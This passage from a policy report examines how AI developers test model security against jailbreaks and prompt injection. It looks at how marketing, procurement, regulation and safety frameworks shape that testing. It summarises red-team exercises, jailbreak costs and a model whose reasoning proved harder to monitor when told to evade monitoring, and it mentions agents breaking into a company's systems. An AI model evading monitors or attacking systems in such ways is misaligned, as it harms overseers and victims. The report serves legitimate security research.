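This is a good reason to keep fixed lists for catching old weaknesses that return. Fixed lists are less useful for measuring progress, because developers can train on known attacks, directly or through similar examples, so the attack success rate on an old list may fall faster than the risk. Fixed lists can also become too easy, as capability benchmarks do. Stanford HAI found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks that includes bias and harmful requests. Those scores are too close together to distinguish the models reliably.

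A better compromise is to keep the attacker the same instead of the attacks. The same program, with the same number of tries, can develop new attacks against each version. OpenAI did this by running GPT-Red on the scenarios from the 2025 contest against successive models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, to just under 4%. The old human attacks no longer worked at all on GPT-5.6, so only the adaptive test could still measure its remaining vulnerability. The comparison would be more convincing with a program that OpenAI had not used in training, since later models had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.

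### Whether more testing has produced more security

A test improves security only if someone acts on the result. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research on Auto Mode is a clear example. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that Auto Mode's automated check had missed. Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

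In the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had worked on. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Rehberger's later attack shows that a real improvement can still leave vulnerabilities.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Xander Davies says that more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public contest. He attributes much larger gains in resistance to jailbreaks to targeted spending on extra filters and training, though he says all the safeguards remain vulnerable. These gains came from building defences as well as testing them, so a developer that doubled its attack tests but left its safeguards unchanged would have no reason to expect the same result.

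FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers an alternative to counting tests. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers could break the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. Every weakness they found was to a known type of attack for which a defence already existed.

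Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models cost the most to break, also publish long accounts of their attack testing. Four models are too few to show that the testing made them more expensive to break, and both companies have also spent heavily on safeguards, which could explain it. Still, the differences in cost suggest that some developers could gain more by adopting known defences than by running more tests.

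The cost of breaking a model's defenses is a more useful measure than the number of tests because it shows what an attacker would have to spend, and it allows comparison between companies that test in different ways. But the measured cost depends on the testers' skill, and the actual cost can fall after publication, even if the model doesn't change, as attack programs become cheaper or someone shares a working jailbreak.

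## How marketing and procurement influence what is tested and published

Capability scores attract more notice from customers, investors and reporters than attack results do, so a developer announcing a new model has a commercial reason to put its coding scores in the launch post and its jailbreak results somewhere else. It may also have a reason to run more capability tests, though this is harder to show. Buyers could change the incentive by asking for attack results before signing a contract, but most purchasing rules and standards concern other things, such as data protection or, in US federal purchasing, politically neutral answers.

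### Why capability scores sell better

Capability scores usually rise from one release to the next. The tables in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra give ordinary capability scores for both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 28 benchmarks, and Astra scores higher on all of them. OpenAI's choice of which benchmarks to print could explain some of that, but Astra is probably better at most tasks.

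Customers can partly check capability claims by using the model. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, suggests that engineering teams measure how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the AI agent. Security is harder to check because a well-defended model and a weak one look the same until somebody attacks the buyer's system. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot easily judge its quality even after using it. Dave and colleagues apply the term to AI capabilities in general, but it fits security better.

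More testing also tends to improve a developer's published capability score and worsen its published security score, unless the developer fixes what the attackers find. A developer can run a capability benchmark under several settings and publish the best result. OpenAI notes that its Astra scores are the maximum at any effort level (how much computing the model spends on a task). Anthropic reports Claude Fable 5.2's score on the coding benchmark FrontierCode at the Xhigh effort setting, and according to Franzen the more expensive Max setting gave a lower score. Both companies disclose the choice. In an attack test, extra attempts help the attacker, and a single success can count against the developer.

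Strong safeguards can make a model look worse in a rival's capability tables. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions, so the tables show blank cells for Claude beside two OpenAI scores. Customers also complain when safeguards block harmless work, and Anthropic later announced an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced these false alarms.

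Press coverage strengthens the incentive. Franzen wrote that the most useful number for enterprise engineering teams was probably $6.72, the average cost of a FrontierCode task with Fable 5.2 at High effort. By his count, one of Anthropic's two new models led on 13 of the 15 score lines in the company's comparison, though he noted that several lines had no score for Google's newest model.

A weakness that a company discloses can become the headline. OpenAI acknowledged in the Astra post that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when explicitly told to evade monitoring in tests. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) ended "admits it is better at hiding". Although the finding concerned the model's own behaviour rather than its resistance to attackers, a company deciding whether to publish a poor jailbreak result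 would have reason to expect similar coverage.

### A simulation of the incentives

Dave and colleagues built these incentives into a simulation of the AI market. It has six model providers, 51 groups of consumers, four types of funder, a regulator, a news outlet and an evaluator that publishes scores. In each monthly round, a provider divides its budget among research, safety and product work. Consumers choose a provider partly by its published scores, and funders favour high scorers, so those providers have more to spend in the next round. Spending on safety makes incidents less likely.

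In the simulation, a provider's published score never falls, because a lower score on a later measurement does not replace the earlier one. Dave and colleagues chose this rule to represent how companies report in public. Random error therefore favours the provider, since a score that is high by chance stays on the leaderboard even if later measurements are lower.

The simulated benchmarks also give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, and too little weight to safety later in a run, when organisations make up a larger share of the customers. Providers gradually learn which investments raise their scores fastest. If those investments differ from what consumers need, benchmark scores can overstate what users get, even though no provider was programmed to cheat.

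Dave and colleagues also tested a common remedy, keeping benchmark questions secret. This reduced the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but increased it on a few, because secrecy changed how much each skill counted towards the score.

The simulation explains how the market could reward capability work over safety work, but it cannot show that real companies behave this way. The researchers set the consumers' needs by hand and modelled the benchmarks on those of 2023. They also treat safety as a single quality, so a provider that improves its resistance to jailbreaks looks the same as one that reduces toxic answers. They present the results as hypotheses to test.

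*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings, so many people benefit from a valid benchmark, but the organisation that builds it captures only a fraction α of that value. In the paper's model, the best investment I for society maximises V − C, where V is the value of a valid benchmark and C is its cost. A private producer maximises αV − C, so it invests less.

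To see how large the effect could be, suppose that an investment of I thousand dollars creates 20√I thousand dollars of value. The best investment for society is then $100,000, but a producer that captures a fifth of the value would invest only $4,000. These numbers are invented, and other assumptions would give a smaller gap.

This underinvestment affects capability benchmarks as well as shared attack tests, so it does not by itself explain why there are fewer attack tests. It would explain the difference if α were larger for capability, which is plausible. A company that funds a hard coding test and gets the top score can advertise the result, but if it funds a hard attack test, it may be paying to publicise its own weaknesses.

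### Competition for leaderboard places

Competition for rank has affected what companies test as well as what they publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena, the ranking site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best rating. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Dave and colleagues cite the paper as documenting leaderboard manipulation.

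Trying many versions can raise a rating without any real improvement. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high. By the Elo formula, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, which a user would hardly notice. But only 15 points separate Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the Elo ranking on AA-Briefcase, so an error of that size could change which model comes first.

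Each private version also involves a round of capability testing. Meta compared dozens of versions on user preference, while its safety documentation for Llama 4 had about one page on dangerous capabilities. This may mean that Meta put more work into preference testing than into risk testing, but nobody outside the company knows how many hours either took.

### Counting the figures in launch announcements

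Launch tables contain the results that companies choose to show customers. The table below sorts the benchmark results in OpenAI's Astra post and on Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, counting each row of scores once. Franzen counted 15 score lines in Anthropic's launch comparison, the same number as on the product page.

| Class of test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capability | 29 | 12 |
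| Dangerous capability | 5 | 3 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 15 |

One of Anthropic's three dangerous-capability lines is a protein design test, which could also be classified as ordinary science. Neither table includes an attack test, however the lines are classified.

The Astra tables also include at least one rival model's score on 23 of the 29 ordinary capability benchmarks and three of the five hacking benchmarks, but on only one of the six alignment tests. A customer can therefore compare Astra's coding with Claude's, but most of the alignment results give scores only for Astra, or for Astra and OpenAI's earlier model.

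OpenAI also publishes comparisons it loses. A Claude model beats Astra on five of the 23 ordinary capability benchmarks for which OpenAI reports a rival's score, including Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% and Astra 57.2%. These benchmarks are well known, and leaving them out might attract more attention than losing on them. No attack test is yet standard enough that readers would notice if it were missing.

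OpenAI's launch post for Astra has only a sentence or two on jailbreaks, with no success rate in its text or tables. Bad results do not explain the omission, because Astra's system card, published for the same launch, reports large gains in resistance to prompt injection. The card's opening summary also describes training Astra to refuse more cautiously when an account has been flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI probably expected most readers of the launch post to care less about attack results, and it had a separate safety post for those who cared more.

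Hacking skill is different because developers advertise it. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's launch post for its October 2026 model, describes the model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". According to Franzen, Google first gave access to selected cybersecurity defenders. It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). OpenAI likewise reports Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench in the second paragraph of its post, and later says that the same skill required stronger safeguards.

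A hacking score can therefore be both a selling point and a safety finding. Counting hacking and biology results as capability raises the capability share to 34 of 40 rows (85%) in the Astra tables and to 15 of 15 in the Fable 5.2 table.

Two companies' tables are a small sample, but the pattern matches a larger count of launch announcements from 2025, in which Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks. The six alignment rows in the Astra post may be a sign that this has begun to change.

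### Where safety has become a selling point

OpenAI introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in the first sentence of its launch post. The company presents this as a benefit to customers, saying they can delegate work with more confidence in the model's judgement. On an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, against 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used the same simple software for every model, but acknowledges that the providers' own safeguards differ.

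Alignment may be easier to sell than resistance to attack because a misaligned agent harms the customer directly, without any attacker. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files is a faulty product to the customer using it, but that customer may never be affected if a stranger jailbreaks the same model.

Anthropic has advertised resistance to jailbreaks too. Its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5 cited the bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, whether or not they used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The post also included a chart of an automated attacker's results against several Claude models and disclosed the UK AI Security Institute's partial success against the safeguards.

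Anthropic used these figures both to market the model and to justify its release. Two months earlier, it had released a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders of critical software, and said wider access would depend on better safeguards. In June it had to persuade the public that the safeguards were now good enough and explain to paying customers why some harmless questions would go to an older model. The post is therefore weak evidence that jailbreak resistance sells a model when no such justification is needed.

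Prompt injection got less attention. Anthropic put its record result on Gray Swan's benchmark in the summary of the Fable 5 system card, but the text of the launch post doesn't mention prompt injection. Anthropic did advertise resistance to these attacks when it made Auto Mode the default in Claude Code, in an announcement for people about to give an agent more freedom on their own machines.

Security claims are also unusually easy to damage, because one publicised break can overshadow many unsuccessful attempts, whereas a model that fails one coding task keeps its place on the leaderboard. Later in June, the US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. That break overshadowed more than 1,000 hours of unsuccessful attempts, although the original claim about universal jailbreaks may still have been accurate. When access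 returned on 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that applies to that technique alone.

By November, Anthropic was emphasizing accomplishments again. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, three working electronic devices, two solved problems in black hole physics, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. A section on safety and alignment comes near the end.

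### What government buyers ask for

US federal agencies are large customers and publish their purchasing rules, so their demands are easier to examine than those of private companies. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to test high-impact systems before deployment, under conditions that reflect the intended use. M-25-22 covers purchasing, and deals mainly with data rights, limits on training with government data, and an agency's ability to change suppliers.

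In December 2025, OMB issued Memorandum M-26-04, which carries out an executive order on what the administration calls "woke AI". Agencies buying a large language model must get basic documents from the vendor, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. Agencies must also give users a way to report unsatisfactory answers. OMB gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures.

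The purpose of M-26-04 is to check that models are truthful and politically neutral. A vendor could meet its request for a model card with one that contains no attack results. An agency may ask for more, and a card from Anthropic or OpenAI would still contain a good deal of security evidence. The rule may encourage a company with no model card to write one, but it gives the company no specific reason to add a jailbreak test.

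Agencies also have to consider the security of cloud services, which the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves against a catalogue of controls in areas such as access, encryption, logging and incident response. Assessors try to break into the service as well. A provider that keeps intruders out of its servers and customers' accounts can pass even if a malicious web page could still make its model follow an attacker's instructions. Approval protects buyers from real risks, but most of the assessment work does not count as model security testing under this report's classification.

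### What companies ask for

Private buyers often send a supplier a questionnaire before they sign a contract. They typically request a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines the supplier's controls for security and related matters, and ask about encryption, staff access and how long the supplier keeps data. Newer questionnaires also cover AI. In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a set of AI controls that includes a section on model security. A buyer who uses it can ask about adversarial attacks, but the supplier may describe a process without giving a success rate.

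ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, has a similar limit. It covers how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal audits. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a management system in place. The standard does not specify a jailbreak benchmark or a maximum attack success rate, so two certified companies can have models with very different resistance to attack.

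The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats security and resilience as qualities of trustworthy AI. A 2024 supplement on generative AI discusses prompt injection and recommends red teaming. A buyer could turn those recommendations into contract terms, but the framework doesn't require buyers to do so.

| Rule or standard | Main concern | Attack results for the model |
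|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-22 | data rights and choice of supplier | not specifically required |
| OMB M-26-04 | truthfulness and political neutrality | not specifically required, but a card may contain them |
| FedRAMP | security of the cloud service | not the main subject |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | how an organisation manages AI | no set test or pass mark |
| NIST framework and supplement | managing AI risks | recommended, not required |

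A survey in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index suggests that AI standards have reached a sizeable minority of organisations. Of the organisations that responded, 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% cited the NIST framework. Some may have cited both, so the share citing at least one could be anywhere from 36% to 69%. The survey doesn't show how many asked a supplier about jailbreaks or prompt injection, or would refuse to buy a model without attack results.

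Data protection can conflict with defences against attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a guide for corporate buyers from the research firm Forrester, treats the policy as a matter of third-party risk and describes Anthropic's limits on access and use. The policy would lower Anthropic's score on a questionnaire that gives the best mark to suppliers that keep no data, although keeping the data may make the models harder to misuse.

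By November, Anthropic had planned an alternative that would automatically monitor prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. According to Anthropic, eligible customers could keep using Fable 5.2 without data retention until the new system was ready. OpenAI was testing its own way to combine customer privacy with safety monitoring. Both companies designed their safeguards around what business customers would accept, which is some of the clearest evidence that buyers influence security work. But this evidence concerns monitoring, and neither company describes adding an attack test in response to customers.

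### Why agents change what buyers want

A chatbot's user mostly risks a bad answer. But if a company gives an agent access to its email and code, an attacker who plants instructions in an incoming message may be able to steal data or change software. The company bears much of that loss, so it has a financial reason to care about prompt injection.

A model that resists attacks better can be worth a lot of money to a buyer. Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 outside messages and web pages a year, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and each attack has a 1% chance of success. The company should expect one successful attack every ten years. If each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. A model with an attack success rate of 0.1% would cut this to $5,000, so the company would save money on average if that model cost less than $45,000 a year extra. The company could instead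 spend the money on limiting what the agent may do without approval.

When a jailbreak helps someone plan a cyberattack, the victims are usually strangers to the company that bought the model. Stronger safeguards may give that company little protection and can interrupt its work. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. Buyers therefore have much more reason to want tests of prompt injection than tests of safeguards against weapons or cybercrime. Governments and the developers themselves have more reason to want tests of those safeguards.

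Anthropic's September 2026 system card fits this account, with nine pages on prompt injection and four on attacks against the cyber safeguards. The launch posts fit it less well. OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer-use model and sells it for work with email, documents and customer records, but its post gives no prompt injection result. The post quotes four customers who praise Astra's coding, creative or legal work, and none mentions resistance to attack. Companies choose which testimonials to publish, so the customers may have asked about security in private.

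### Whether buyers and marketing caused the pattern

The evidence that marketing affects what developers publish is fairly strong. OpenAI had favourable attack results for Astra but still filled its launch tables with other tests. Anthropic published attack figures in the launch post for Fable 5, when it had to defend a controversial release. Both companies seem to have chosen results to suit their audiences.

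It is less clear whether marketing also determines which tests companies run. Competition for rank created capability testing in one case, Arena's private versions. An interviewee at a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that business motives matter, though the interviewee was speaking only about tests of social impact. But advertising alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to search GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks, since the company's launch posts contain few measurements of them.

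Federal purchasing was probably not the original cause of attack testing, because OpenAI was testing for jailbreaks by 2023 and for prompt injection by February 2025, before any of the three OMB memoranda. By the time OMB asked vendors for model cards, the leading companies had been publishing them for years. The request could have more effect on developers with little documentation, but a new card from one of them after March 2026 would not be enough to show that effect, since legal duties or public criticism could also have prompted it.

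xAI shows how difficult the causes are to separate. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had just released Grok 4 without publishing any safety results, so a public card was evidently not a condition of the award, although the department may have seen results privately. By the time xAI published one in August, it had a major government customer, but it had also faced a month of criticism.

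Contracts would provide better evidence. If a large buyer began requiring its suppliers to report an attack success rate for a stated number of attempts, and those suppliers added the test while other developers didn't, the requirement would be a likely cause. Most contracts and completed questionnaires are private, so this could already have happened without appearing in any public document.

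## Regulation, company safety frameworks and incidents

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the main AI rules in Europe and the United States that requires adversarial testing. California's act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the tests. OpenAI was already testing for dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks before either requirement began, so these laws didn't start that work, though they may have spread it to other companies. The companies' own safety policies explain more of the adversarial testing than the laws do, because they require working safeguards once a model passes a threshold for dangerous capability. Incidents have also had visible effects, most clearly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

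### What the US government asked for in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have employees and outsiders red-team their models, and would publish reports on what new models could and couldn't do. The subjects for red teaming included help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-replication and bias. Most of these are dangerous capabilities, so a company could test for them on an unrestricted model without ever trying a jailbreak.

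Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies developing models above a very high computing threshold to report the results of their red-team tests to the government, but not to the public. The order defined red teaming broadly, as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities. Until official guidance existed, companies had to report results on subjects such as biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, which are mostly dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

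### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This is the clearest legal requirement for attack testing in any of these rules, but "adversarial testing" is broader than security testing and could also cover expert red teaming of an unrestricted model, which measures dangerous capability.

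The Safety and Security chapter of a July 2025 code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Assessing them takes both dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations. The chapter also requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base their decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable therefore needs evidence from people or programs that attacked that safeguard.

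Companies can choose whether to sign the *Code of Practice*. It guides them in showing that they comply with the EU AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties under the Act. Meta, for example, declined to sign but is not exempt from Article 55.

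Much of the resulting documentation never becomes public. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based on the Safety and Security chapter, with sections on reports about each model, independent outside assessors and the resources a company devotes to managing risk. Officials who receive such material could learn more about a company's testing effort than any reader of its system cards. But the Act's confidentiality rules cover what officials obtain, so European requirements can lead companies to test more without disclosing more in their system cards.

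### California, New York and the June 2026 order

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* lists four duties for the developers it covers:

- publish a safety framework
- publish a report before offering a new model
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
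- report critical safety incidents to the same office.

Under California's act, a company's safety framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The risks include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain cyberattacks and serious crimes, and a model that evades its developer's control. A company therefore has to describe its testing for dangerous capabilities. The act does not require a specific jailbreak test or set a maximum attack success rate.

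An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but the final act includes neither, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. Both apply only to large frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while they were still bills. The RAISE Act requires these developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents quickly, but its main duties don't begin until January 2027. So it can't explain the tests that companies published in 2025, and it could have affected the 2026 cards only if companies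 prepared early.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before a release (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order also calls for classified benchmarks of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

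The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order encourages early access but does not require it, and that it explicitly does not create a licensing system. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Later that month, export controls over a jailbreak technique led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, which gave other developers a reason to take that risk seriously.

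| Rule | Dates | Attack testing | Dangerous-capability testing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | possible as part of red teaming | named subjects, voluntary | public reports |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | report red-team results | report red-team results | to the government |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | law in 2024, duty from August 2025 | required, loosely defined | required as part of model evaluation | mainly to officials |
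| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | safeguards must withstand attack | required for four risks | mainly to officials |
| California's SB 53 | signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | no set test | company must explain its method | public and to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | no set test | company must explain its method | public and to the state |
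| June 2026 executive order | framework due August 2026 | not required | government tests of hacking ability | voluntary early access |

### How a danger threshold leads to attack tests

California's act and the European code both rely on frameworks that companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a framework should work. The company sets a risk threshold, often a level of capability, and a standard that its safeguards must meet if a model reaches that threshold. Checking whether a model has reached the threshold requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, and checking the safeguards usually requires a security test.

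OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A group of company leaders reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

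OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how the first step works. On 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But the model had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four tests for the High biology threshold, and OpenAI treated it as High.

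The second step depends on the kind of ability. For a model rated High in biology or cyber, the framework requires safeguards against misuse and suggests testing them through red teaming, public jailbreak bounties and jailbreak benchmarks. For a model rated High in self-improvement, it requires only controls that protect the company's systems and model weights. The GPT-5.6 card has 11 pages on self-improvement, but the framework would not call for a jailbreak test of that ability even if the model had passed the High threshold.

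OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards in the April 2025 version of the framework. In the change log, it rejects "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". A low score on such a rerun may show only that the model refuses a plainly worded question. An attack test shows whether the model still refuses when someone rewords the question, so the change gave OpenAI a reason to do more security testing.

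On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused work that didn't comply with its new controls, and released Astra on 3 September with its strongest safeguards so far.

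OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations and searching for new methods. One measured part of this work used about 200,000 GPU hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI reported 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, but because of that exclusion, the lower figure doesn't show that it did less testing for Astra. The internal attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' policies. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against those jailbreaks.

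Four outside firms also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. A cyber jailbreak had to get past the company's policies, and OpenAI then used the hacking benchmark ExploitBench to measure how much hacking skill the jailbroken model kept. The benchmark, which measures dangerous capability when safeguards are off, becomes part of a security test when an attacker has to get past them first.

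OpenAI's card also lists an evaluation by the testing group SecureBio under red teaming for jailbreaks. SecureBio checked whether the safeguards refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Unless SecureBio disguised the requests, this is a harmlessness test rather than an attack test.

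The framework may also help explain why dangerous-capability tests fill so many more pages than attack tests. OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations and the scope of its testing for every major release. For a model above High, it promises "information about safeguards", which could be a description with no test results. It also expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new stress-testing. Attack testing could therefore jump when a model first crosses a threshold and grow slowly afterwards.

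Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. The company published the compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and the Fable 5.1 card links it to California and EU law. The framework sorts models into tiers. For influence campaigns, a Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure work, and a Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight.

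Anthropic tested an unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 and decided it had not conclusively passed Tier 2, because nobody had established how well its campaigns worked on real people. In cyber, the company judged the model to be close to Tier 2 but applied the stronger safeguards. A company can therefore start building and testing safeguards because it expects a model to reach a threshold, before any test shows that it has.

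### How firmly the frameworks bind companies

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would act "as appropriate". The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may still test thoroughly.

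OpenAI's framework also leaves the company discretion in several places. The attack tests it lists are only examples, and it promises outside stress tests only if the company thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements under certain conditions, including a public announcement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

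California has given these documents some legal force. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could make companies keep their promises, but could also lead them to promise less. It is easier to show that a company broke a commitment to 500 hours of jailbreak testing for each release than a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

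### Whether the tests followed the rules

The early dates don't fit the idea that laws caused the growth in testing. If laws were the cause, new kinds of test should appear after lawmakers announce a duty, and mainly at the companies it covers. OpenAI was using outside red-teamers by 2022 and tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks before the model's launch in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework dates from 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, well before the European and Californian duties began.

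It is harder to tell whether regulation prompted later tests, because companies can prepare for a law before it applies. When OpenAI listed jailbreak resistance as a separate evaluation in December 2024, the EU AI Act was already law but Article 55 didn't yet apply. OpenAI named prompt injection as a testing target in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the 2023 order, so the revocation didn't stop new kinds of attack test from appearing. People familiar with OpenAI's testing reported shorter test periods that April, but press accounts linked these to competition.

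The Future of Life Institute counted dangerous-capability pages in July 2025 and July 2026. The European duty and California's act both took effect between the two counts, yet the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI barely changed. Anthropic says that much of its compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years, and that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning such commitments. A law can prevent cutbacks without adding any pages, but the counts would reflect this only if companies would otherwise have cut back.

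Meta and xAI, which had published little, changed much more. xAI published its risk management framework on 20 August 2025, the day it last updated its belated card for Grok 4. The European duty had begun 18 days earlier, and xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter. The timing suggests that the law may have prompted xAI to publish, but European law didn't require a public card, and xAI was also under heavy criticism.

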